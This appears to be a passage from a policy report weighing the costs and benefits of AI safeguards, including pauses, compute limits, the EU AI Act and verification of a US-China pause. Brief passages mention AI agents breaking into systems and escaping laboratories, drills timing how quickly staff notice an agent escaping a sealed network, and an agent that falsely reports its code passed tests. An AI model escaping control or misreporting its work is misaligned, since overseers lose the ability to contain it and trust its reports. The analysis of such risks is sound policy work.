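
Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have asked experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 214 people completed all three rounds.

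For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion of financial loss, or comparable damage to things such as democracy. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would make practical and cost-effective efforts.

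One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race among developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to catastrophe without new safeguards, with a 95% confidence range of 12.0% to 21.6%. With practical safeguards, their average estimate fell to about 7%. Only dangerous AI capabilities and AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks had average severity ratings as high as that of competitive dynamics.

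These figures are opinions and don't measure how often races cause harm. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists in a risk may overestimate it, and that people who worry about AI may be more willing to take part. In long-range forecasting studies, experts have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters did. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America.

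The fall from 16.6% to 7% bears most directly on safeguards, but it is hard to interpret. The experts weren't told which safeguards governments would adopt, so one may have imagined a licensing law and another a voluntary code. They also expected less severe harm from all 24 risks once safeguards were in place. The definition of competitive dynamics covers companies as well as states, so the result doesn't isolate rivalry between governments. The study shows that many specialists believe safeguards would help, but it doesn't show which ones.

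### What would settle the question

The most useful missing figure is how much AI agents are used, because 80 incidents in a million hours of work would be far more worrying than 80 in a billion. Governments could require developers to report usage, incidents and near misses, using the same definitions and severity scale every year.

Governments could test a safeguard by introducing it in stages. Suppose 20 developers already report every incident, and a government requires ten of them, chosen at random, to monitor their internal tests from January and the others from July. From the six months before January to the six months after, incidents per million hours fall from 8 to 5 in the first group and from 8 to 7 in the second. Something other than the rule probably accounts for a fall of 1 in both groups, so the best estimate is that the rule prevented 2 incidents per million hours. Comparing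 the damage per incident in the same way would give the rule's effect on severity.

Governments can't use staged rules to measure protection against catastrophes that have never happened. They would have to rely instead on near misses and on drills in which testers let an agent try to escape from a sealed copy of a network and time how long staff take to notice.

Publishing the Pentagon's review would settle more about Minab than any statistics could. The review could show whether the school was on the no-strike list, who saw the warnings about old intelligence, and how long anyone spent checking the recommendation before the missiles were launched.

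## What safeguards cost a country's position

Even a safeguard that works requires a developer or country to give up some speed, performance or money. But a country can spend a lot on a safeguard without slowing down, and some safeguards leave it further ahead than it would otherwise be. Opponents of AI rules nevertheless tend to count everything given up as ground lost to China. Safeguards also differ in which lead they put at risk. A pause in training threatens a lead in building frontier AI, while a badly designed rule for hospital software slows a country's use of AI and has no effect on who builds the best model.

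### Time, money and advantage

Pauses and long tests before release delay a developer, and the delay is longer when other work has to wait. A three-month test sets a developer back three months if its engineers stand idle, and much less if they work on the next model in the meantime.

Incident reporting costs money but hardly delays development. A developer with 1,000 engineers that assigns five of them to reporting gives up 0.5% of its engineering work. Safety research diverts more resources, because it needs the same specialists and chips as capabilities research.

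Security against theft and work on reliability can improve a country's position. Good security stops a rival from copying a model, and customers prefer software that does what they asked.

People who say that a cautious country falls behind are usually thinking of pauses in AI development. According to Fudan University's summary of one report, the report argued that a laboratory that pauses alone loses ground technically and commercially without making the world safer. The risk is smaller for a country, because its government can make all domestic laboratories pause together.

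Companies sometimes pause unilaterally. Sam Altman said the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards, partly because its forthcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was also moving resources to safety. No law required this, and OpenAI evidently thought that carrying on as before would be worse for it than pausing.

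### Why six weeks became two or three days

Anthropic's delay of November 2026 is the best-documented case. The company put off pretraining its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Dario Amodei first wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights, the numbers a thief would have to copy to steal it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

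*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a far smaller figure from the AI Futures Project's model, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate.

The figures differ because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. During those six weeks, its staff could still test ideas, improve existing models and use them to write code. The company lost only the extra help that a newer model would have given. If that model would have made research 6% faster, going without it for 42 days loses about 2.5 days of progress (42 × 0.06). The AI Futures Project's calculation is more elaborate, but this one shows how delaying one model by six weeks can delay the field by only a few days.

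Anthropic may still lose customers to OpenAI if they have to wait six weeks longer for its next model. The United States loses very little, because three days is less than 2% of a six-month lead over China and the other American developers didn't have to stop.

Amodei wanted stronger security in place before there was a new model to steal, and Anthropic gets six weeks to work on that however little the field slows down. A slowdown of two or three days would achieve little if the aim had been to postpone dangerous AI.

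The delay may have set Anthropic back less or more than it seems. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have used its chips for later stages of training anyway. Another pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which could slow it down more than the delay.

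A shorter delay has a larger effect if the developer repeats it. Amodei proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable new model can help improve future ones, and Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence. Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

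| Safeguard | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for each new model | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait for each new model | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait for each new model | about 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

The 14-day wait gains more time than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model, and each late model further delays the next. But Gould and Bostock conclude that the waiting periods wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Their estimates come from the same model as Lifland's, so the agreement between them isn't evidence that the model is right.

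Restrictions on compute could slow development for much longer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long a person would need. If compute grows at half its usual rate, so does this length. For example, if the length would normally double every six months, it would grow 16-fold in two years. At half that rate, the same growth would take four years. A country that accepted such a limit alone would lose two years, far more than any estimate of the American lead.

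### What Moonshot gave up

Some safeguards lower a model's performance instead of taking time. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. The Next Web reported that this cut its score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%, so the filtering removed about a sixth of the improvement the new model would otherwise have made.

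Moonshot doesn't seem to have lost its position. By Raschka's comparison, its model was still the best that anyone could download in December. But the public didn't gain much protection either. The model fails 19% of a hacking test instead of the 9.5% it would have failed otherwise, but passing 81% still makes it capable of hacking. Anyone who downloads it can also train it on the material that was left out.

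Hacking may be one of the more expensive abilities to remove from a model, because companies that defend networks look for the same flaws as attackers and might choose a less restricted American model instead. A filter for chemical weapons should lose a developer less business, because few paying customers want help making a nerve agent. The cost of one filter on one model therefore doesn't establish what safeguards cost in general.

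### When safety is also quality

Suppose a software firm's AI agent sometimes reports that its code has passed a test when it hasn't. The agent's developer spends $100 million to make its agents honest and earns $70 million in extra profit because customers trust them. An accountant could record the cost of safety as $100 million, or as $30 million after subtracting the extra profit. If the extra profit were $120 million, the developer would have done the work even if it had no interest in safety.

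In laboratories too, safety work is hard to separate from work that helps a developer compete. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures Project, proposes that developers use at least 25% of their compute for safety research. It expects most research to mix safety and capabilities, and companies to know far more than any regulator about which is which. It assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute on them directly, so the equivalent of a fifth of the safety compute would also help the company compete.

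To discourage companies from disguising capabilities research as safety research, the group would make them publish the results and most of the code. A company that did this would then pay for all of the research and share the benefit with its competitors. But companies would keep their best methods out of the published work, so they might study the safety of systems unlike the ones they use. The group would therefore begin with a requirement of about 5%.

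Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that markets discipline a company better when its product harms the buyer than when it harms outsiders, particularly if the harm is catastrophic. Trout works for an AI underwriting company and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks, but the distinction doesn't depend on that proposal. A hospital that buys faulty scanner software can change supplier, but Hugging Face couldn't protect itself from OpenAI's agents that way.

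The think tank CNAS (2026) divides the AI market into businesses, consumers, governments and developers' own internal use, and finds that demand for safety and security varies among them. Internal use, where the Hugging Face attack began, has no outside customer to complain.

Companies that want to sell more have a reason to make AI reliable, so governments can leave some of that work to them. Governments have a better reason to pay for research that prevents harm to third parties. Trout adds that safety research has high upfront costs and that competitors share the benefits, so companies do too little of it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, calls the slow progress on AI assurance (checking that systems are safe) a market failure. It notes that public money for medical research increased innovation without driving out private investment.

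### The $10 billion research programme

In March 2026, RAND published a study of a $10 billion national research programme to make AI trustworthy, safe and secure. Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026) describes the method as break-even analysis under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. This kind of analysis works out how much the programme would have to achieve to be worth the money, and leaves readers to judge whether that is likely.

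Suppose there is a 4% chance of an AI disaster that would cost the United States $1 trillion. The expected loss is $40 billion, and a $10 billion safeguards programme breaks even if it reduces the chance to 3%. If the disaster would cost only $100 billion, the expected loss is $4 billion, so even a programme that eliminated the risk would need other benefits, such as more reliable products, to break even.

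A safeguards programme could also recover its cost by preventing smaller accidents. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), another RAND paper, cites estimates of more than $5 billion in losses for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide. Preventing two AI failures of that size would save American firms at least as much as the programme cost.

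The sum is large for research but small for the AI industry. It is about three times what the federal government spent on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year (about $3.3 billion, according to CSIS), and about a fifth of what the Pentagon requested for AI for 2027. New Lines Institute (2026) proposes a much cheaper programme of $1.5 billion over five years, arguing that today's most versatile AI isn't reliable enough for the most sensitive uses.

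Neither programme would require a developer to wait. Any effect on American leadership in building AI would come mainly from researchers leaving capabilities work to join. Publishing the results would also help China, but the United States would benefit too if the research prevented accidents that cross borders.

### Precautions that put a country ahead

Jackson argues that the country whose benefits from AI most exceed the damage will do best, even if another country gets powerful AI first.

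Suppose country A starts using such AI two years before country B. Each gains 100 a year from it, but A loses 60 a year to accidents and B, which has prepared better, loses 40. That leaves A with 40 a year and B with 60, so B's total catches up with A's at the end of year six. Jackson also allows for accidents that spread. If A's accidents also do 10 of damage a year in B from year one, B doesn't catch up until the end of year twelve.

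These numbers are invented, and Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical. The argument also fails if the race is decisive, because if one country used its two-year lead to dominate the other, the later comparison would never take place. The argument is more persuasive about ordinary use, where a hospital or power company that recovers quickly from a failure gets more out of AI than one that doesn't.

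The armed forces have their own reasons to want reliable systems. A second paper from CNAS (2026) describes how a timing error in the software of an American Patriot battery let an Iraqi missile through in 1991, killing 28 American soldiers. In 2003, Patriot systems shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three allied crew. Such failures led to decades of investment in testing. In these cases, the side that skipped a test also suffered the deaths, which gave the Pentagon a reason to test its systems regardless of what its rivals did.

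The commercial evidence is weaker. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market drives customers away, and the Federation of American Scientists cites a poll in which only 32% of Americans trusted AI. But ChatGPT gained hundreds of millions of users in 2025, so many people use products they don't fully trust. Distrust may matter more in hospitals and banks, where mistakes are serious and someone is held responsible for them.

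A serious accident could change public opinion quickly. Matheny, then head of RAND, told Congress in 2023 that a major AI accident in the United States could dissolve the country's lead in AI, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. The incidents of 2026 have not had that effect, but none of the known break-ins by AI agents caused damage on the scale of a nuclear accident.

Security is the safeguard with the clearest effect on a country's position. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, but Chinese spies copy each new American model a month after developers finish it, so the real lead is one month. If the developers spend two months on security that stops the theft, the real lead grows to six months. The AI Futures Project says that American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, and that slowing down while improving security could leave the United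 States with a larger lead when AI surpasses people.

A reputation for safety can also attract staff. Amodei says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, those companies become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious interest in telling this story. The effect should be stronger between companies than between governments, because a researcher can change employers in San Francisco far more easily than move to another country.

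### What the EU AI Act costs

When the European Commission proposed its AI law in 2021, it estimated that a company supplying a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000 would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on proving that it had. Together, these come to between 5% and 9% of the system's value.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of AI regulation, predicted a far larger burden that year. It put the cost at €31 billion over five years and expected AI investment to fall by almost 20%. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the highest cost rate applied only to firms that weren't already doing any of the required work. A firm that already tests its software and keeps records would have much less to add. The two sides disagreed partly about how much safety companies would pay for without a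 law.

All these figures are forecasts made before the EU finished writing the Act. Investment data can't yet confirm or refute them, because the duties on high-risk systems may not apply until December 2027. American companies also attracted far more private AI investment than European ones before the Act came into force in August 2024, so the present gap isn't evidence of the Act's effect.

After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, the economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman found that venture capital deals for European technology firms fell relative to those for American firms. A broad European law can therefore move investment, at least in the short run. But the data protection law covers almost any business that handles personal data, whereas the AI Act's most expensive duties apply to a narrower group.

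The AI Act also applies to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, which limits the disadvantage to European firms in their home market. The burden of compliance depends more on a company's size than on its nationality. A fixed cost of €5 million is 25% of annual sales for a company that sells €20 million a year, and 0.025% for one that sells €20 billion. Helping small firms comply could reduce their burden without weakening the rules for large ones.

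### What a government can afford alone

The United States could require incident reporting, monitoring of internal tests and strong security without endangering its lead in building frontier AI. A 14-day wait before each new model helps with research would not endanger that lead either. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei believes the American advantage is large enough for reasonable precautions. The estimates support him for safeguards on this scale.

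It is harder to judge whether a wait of 60 to 90 days is worthwhile. A delay of several months could use up much of the American lead. But Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too, though it is uncertain by how much.

No country can slow its AI development alone for many years without falling too far behind its rivals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take that long, so the United States would need an agreement with China. If talks failed, Lifland would have American developers go as slowly as they could without losing to China.

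Britain, Canada and Australia have less to lose from strict safeguards, because none of them leads in building frontier AI. Strict rules could still slow their use of it, particularly if foreign developers decided that a small market didn't justify the work of complying. These countries therefore have a reason to copy a larger market's requirements where possible, so that developers can do that work once.

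Developers could make it much clearer how long safety testing delays a release by publishing the dates on which they finish training, testing and all other preparations. If a company finishes training a model on 1 March, has everything else ready on 25 March and completes its safety tests on 31 March, the tests have delayed the release by six days, not by the thirty since training ended. To measure the AI Act's effect on investment, researchers could compare European companies whose products fall just inside the high-risk category with similar companies just outside it, before and after the duties apply. If investment fell only in the first group, the law would be the likely cause.

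## Whether rival governments can agree on limits

A country that slows down alone may fall behind a rival that doesn't. If both slow down by the same amount, neither gains on the other, and both have more time to make their systems safe. People who favour mutual restraint say this answers the main objection to expensive safeguards. But each government would need good evidence that the other was keeping its word, and AI research is easier to hide than missiles.

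### What both sides would gain

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends the earlier model of racing companies to two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind. In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both race. It falls to 27% if both pause work on AI capabilities for 12 months but continue safety research.

A leader that pauses alone for 12 months does almost as well, at 29%, but if the leader pauses any longer, the follower overtakes it. A joint pause can last longer, and after 24 months the probability falls to 7%.

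That last figure assumes that once one country finishes developing AI that surpasses human scientists, the danger from both countries' systems ends, for instance because that country uses its AI for defence. If each country's AI instead stays dangerous until that country finishes, the probability is 79% even with the 24-month pause. The benefit of a long pause therefore depends heavily on what happens after it.

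Restraint by one side can even increase the risk of catastrophe. Gan tests a rule that slows the leader whenever the monthly risk reaches a ceiling. With no rival, the rule cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 65%. With a rival still racing, it raises the worldwide probability from 80% to 97%, because the leader slows down when AI is most dangerous and the follower catches up at that point.

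### From a hotline to a verified pause

The least demanding proposal is for governments to tell each other about serious incidents. If AI agents escaped from a foreign laboratory, a government that was told could warn its hospitals and power companies, and would be less likely to mistake the accident for an attack. Governments could also exchange methods for testing models, and neither step would require any of them to slow AI development.

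In a more ambitious bargain, the leader would share knowledge with the laggard, and the laggard would give up a dangerous technology in return. Eoghan Stafford and Robert Trager modelled this bargain in *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The agency helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they don't divert material to weapons.

Such a bargain might work with the hostile laggard described earlier, which gambled on an unsafe system but would have waited if defeat had seemed less bad. The leader could make defeat easier to accept by sharing enough of its medical and industrial AI.

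Sharing knowledge is risky because it also helps a lagging government catch up. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. A leader in AI could share access to finished services, which it can cut off, and keep its methods secret. Even then, the lagging government could train its own models on the output of those services.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A goes much further. As Gan describes it, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country declares its compute and opens its research to scrutiny. Inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train models only in audited centres.

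Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, asks what governments must do now if they want to be able to stop AI development later. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers have drafted an international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Barnett describes a regime in which governments would ban training above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory and restrict research that would undermine the ban. People could keep using existing models that were not catastrophically dangerous.

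Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model, because stopping its use would be far harder than preventing its training. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The largest downloadable models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a country that deleted its model might be unable to prove to a rival that no copy remained.

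### How long a pause could last

Gan's model asks when two countries that distrust each other would both keep to a pause. It has five steps.

1. **The follower needs time to catch up.** Suppose the leader is 60 units ahead and the follower advances 10 units a month, 8 by learning from the leader and 2 through its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to learn. Once the gap is 30 units, it gains only 4 a month from the leader and 2 from its own work. It therefore takes 12 months to close a gap that it would have covered in 6 at its original speed.

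2. **Each country compares four outcomes.** It values survival at 1 and strategic control at 4, and expects half of that control unless one country gets decisively ahead. The risk of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and a race is worth 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0. A successful secret advance is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2, while the country left waiting gets 0.6.

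3. **Inspectors must make cheating a bad bet.** If they catch the cheat in time, the other country resumes development and both are back in a race worth 1.0. With a 32% chance of being caught, cheating is worth 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as complying.

4. **Inspections must cost less than the agreement gains.** A joint pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

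5. **The time available to respond shrinks.** Both countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later can move faster. Inspectors have fewer months in which to catch it, and more intensive inspections cost more.

| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough inspections | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
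| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. After that, pausing is worth less to them than the 1.0 they would get from racing. The visible gap between them hasn't changed, so a government that watched only the quality of its rival's models would miss the growing danger.

If inspections cost half as much, the pause can last until month 31.8. If they cost twice as much, the countries never agree to it. The pause shortens to 10.9 months if the leader needs two months to restart its programme. If the follower also commits to as much safety research as the leader and inspectors can verify this, the pause lasts until month 25.5, because cooperation is then safer and worth more.

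Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would probably need much cheaper inspections or a limit on new chips. In the model, the time to respond shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing compute as well would keep that time from shrinking.

Agreement is harder when the two countries have equal compute. A follower six months behind could then catch up in 4.4 months, so the countries could begin a pause only if inspections were cheaper than in the main example. American chip controls may therefore make an agreement easier to enforce, although they could also make China less willing to sign one.

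### Which of Gan's numbers are assumptions

The six-month gap and the 12 months for China to close it are both judgements, not measurements, that Gan took from the AI Futures Project. Gan then calculated that the follower must get about 81% of its initial progress by learning from the leader.

Gan also chose the values of survival and control, the three risks, and the costs of development and inspections. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that the leader always needs 12 months to make a successful secret advance. Gan calculates how the follower's catch-up time falls, but the date the agreement fails depends on all these choices, so month 18.9 is an illustration and not a forecast of how long a treaty would last.

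The results depend most on the assumed risks. In the main example, governments think a race is 40% likely to end in catastrophe. If they instead use the 80% from Gan's simulation, a leader that discovers cheating at the start would rather keep waiting than join such a dangerous race. Its threat to restart is therefore not believable, and inspections can't deter cheating. Six months of safety research make the threat believable, but the pause then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan's simulation instead starts from a 25% risk for a country developing AI at full speed, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement ends almost immediately.

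Gan also assumes that a follower wins if it overtakes the paused leader, which probably makes agreement look harder than it is. In the simulation, a leader that ignored the cheating and restarted on schedule after 36 months would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists. If governments cared only about who built such AI first, the follower would have much less reason to cheat.

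### What inspectors could check

New chips are the easiest to track. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all the best AI chips, using equipment from a handful of suppliers. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially smuggled ones. Most of the world's AI computing power is in large data centres, which satellites can see, but governments may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into military sites.

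Inspectors at a data centre would need to tell whether its chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Devices attached to the hardware might detect the difference without revealing what customers were doing, but a skilled government might tamper with them. If neither side trusted the devices, the governments could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it, which would be convincing but would leave the chips unused.

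Research is the hardest activity to check. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a finding that developers worked out about half of the new methods in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect.

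Restrictions on research matter because better methods reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Estimates that Barnett cites put the reduction at 3-fold to 60-fold a year. If it is tenfold, a dangerous model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take 1,000 in two years and 100 in three. Inspectors who could find 1,000 chips but not 100 would become unable to detect the training during the third year.

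Scher lists 28 ways to enforce limits on research. Inspectors could interview researchers, since perhaps tens of thousands of people worldwide have the relevant skills. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does with 10% to 30% of the fines it collects. Inspectors could also work full time inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. Scher acknowledges that some methods on the list aren't ready and others may prove undesirable.

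If AI systems do most of the research, inspectors will have fewer people to interview, and a government could copy the systems and run them in secret. But a government could also agree to constant surveillance of these systems, which would raise fewer legal and moral objections than constant surveillance of human researchers.

### Missiles, refrigerants and AI models

Rival governments have agreed to limit nuclear weapons and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but both were easier to monitor than AI research.

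| | Nuclear arms control | Montreal Protocol | A pause in frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries needed | Mainly the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia | Nearly every country | The United States and China at first, and more as training gets cheaper |
| What they give up | Some of their weapons | Chemicals that industry could replace | Better AI for the economy and armed forces |
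| What outsiders can detect | Missile silos, bombers and submarines | Banned gases in the air | Large data centres, but not small groups of chips |

Nuclear treaties could work despite some uncertainty about compliance because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have decided a war. If winning the race to develop AI gave one side a decisive advantage, a single hidden project could matter far more.

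Gan cites an American assessment from 1989 of how to verify START, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. It divided verification into collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having a response ready in time. An AI agreement would need all three. A satellite photograph of a new Chinese data centre would be little use if American officials spent a year arguing about what was inside.

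The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Governments could join at a moderate cost because industry found substitutes. Scientists could detect cheating by measuring the air, without entering a factory. In 2018, they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned gas and later traced much of it to eastern China, after which emissions fell. Governments could not detect a secret AI training run this way, because it leaves no comparable trace.

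The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 may be a closer comparison for AI research. Biological laboratories are small and have legitimate uses, and the treaty provided for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and ran a large secret weapons programme anyway. That history is a strong argument against an AI treaty based on promises, but a weaker one against a treaty with inspectors, who would at least have a chance of finding the largest sites.

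### What Trump and Xi have agreed

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, the United States and China agreed to begin a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Before the next summit, Stan pointed out that they had signed nothing (*The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two countries held their first dialogue in September as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

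Xi then met Trump in Washington for their summit on 24 and 25 September. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical. Both governments said they would hold a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with another session by or in November, and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence" and China called it AI, although the White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

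Neither announcement limits what a country may build or provides for inspections. Mills (2026) reported in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saw "no specific new AI developments" in the meeting. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave American regulation "exactly where it is". Analysts told CBS News that the working groups could still help prevent disputes from escalating.

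On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Without a common threshold for alerts, one government could decide an event was too minor to report while the other waited for an important warning.

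When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported the American account, in which Bessent said they had also agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

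A promise to involve a human may change little. If David Petraeus is right that a person made the final decision to strike the school in Minab, the strike would have satisfied the agreement as Bessent described it. A useful rule would specify what the person must check and how much time they must have.

It isn't clear whether the dialogue session planned for November took place. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article published on 24 November by the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) suggested that the US and China should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

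### The sceptics' case

Sceptics have plenty of evidence so far. After three summits in one year, the two governments have a dialogue, a planned alert channel and some broad principles. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent said after Shenzhen that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. An agreement to stop making AI more capable would require a complete change of policy.

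Supporters can reply that modest steps are useful even if no treaty follows. The former American officials in Chow's report say talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Beijing can learn about American AI in the same way, so each government must weigh what it gains against what it reveals.

Some sceptics suspect that China wants talks in order to weaken the chip controls. The Shenzhen meeting is evidence that the two issues can be separated. Three days earlier, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, yet Xi still agreed to the principle on military AI. That principle required very little of China, though, and Beijing might demand much more in return for letting inspectors into its data centres.

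Inspections could also expose secrets unrelated to cheating. Gan cites Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can tell that a laboratory isn't training a banned model may also learn how it trains permitted ones. Scher suggests that an AI reviewer could read the code and report only violations, but both sides would have to trust the reviewer. Gan's price for inspections leaves out this loss of secrecy, so the real cost could be higher.

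No agreement can make cheating impossible, but its supporters aim only to deter it. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of being caught in time is enough to deter a country from cheating. That will not satisfy a government that thinks losing the race would mean losing its independence, because a rival that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

The need for inspectors also depends on how dangerous governments think it is to advance alone. Gan puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% when one country cheats. If both governments believed it was 40%, an undetected advance would be worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.8 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 from a joint pause, so neither would want to cheat even if it could never be caught. This would be the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe.

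I think the hardest objection for supporters of limits to answer is that governments may agree to them only after a disaster frightens them, and by then dangerous models may already exist.

 

Barnett proposes tracking chips and keeping their production concentrated while that is still fairly cheap, without yet deciding whether to halt anything. A government can stop monitoring data centres whenever it likes, but better training methods and copied models are almost impossible to take back.

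### What would settle the matter

Governments could test inspections before relying on them. Suppose the United States and Britain each hid 20 groups of chips, 10 large and 10 small, and gave the other six months to find them. If inspectors found 9 of the large groups and 1 of the small ones, a ban on large training runs might be enforceable, but a ban on small experiments would not be. The exercise would also show what inspections cost, and Gan's result depends on that more than on almost any other input. China might hide chips better than an ally would, so the results would be an upper limit on what inspectors could find in China.

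Researchers could also measure how much China depends on American progress by checking whether Chinese models improve more slowly when American developers delay or withhold their own. If they do, a pause would leave the leader more time to respond to cheating. If their pace hardly changes, the leader would have less time than Gan assumes.

The incident channel will be easier to judge. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese system, or the reverse, both governments could publish when the developer found out, when the warning arrived and how the other side responded. If they can't pass on a warning within a few days, they are unlikely to manage inspections of each other's data centres.
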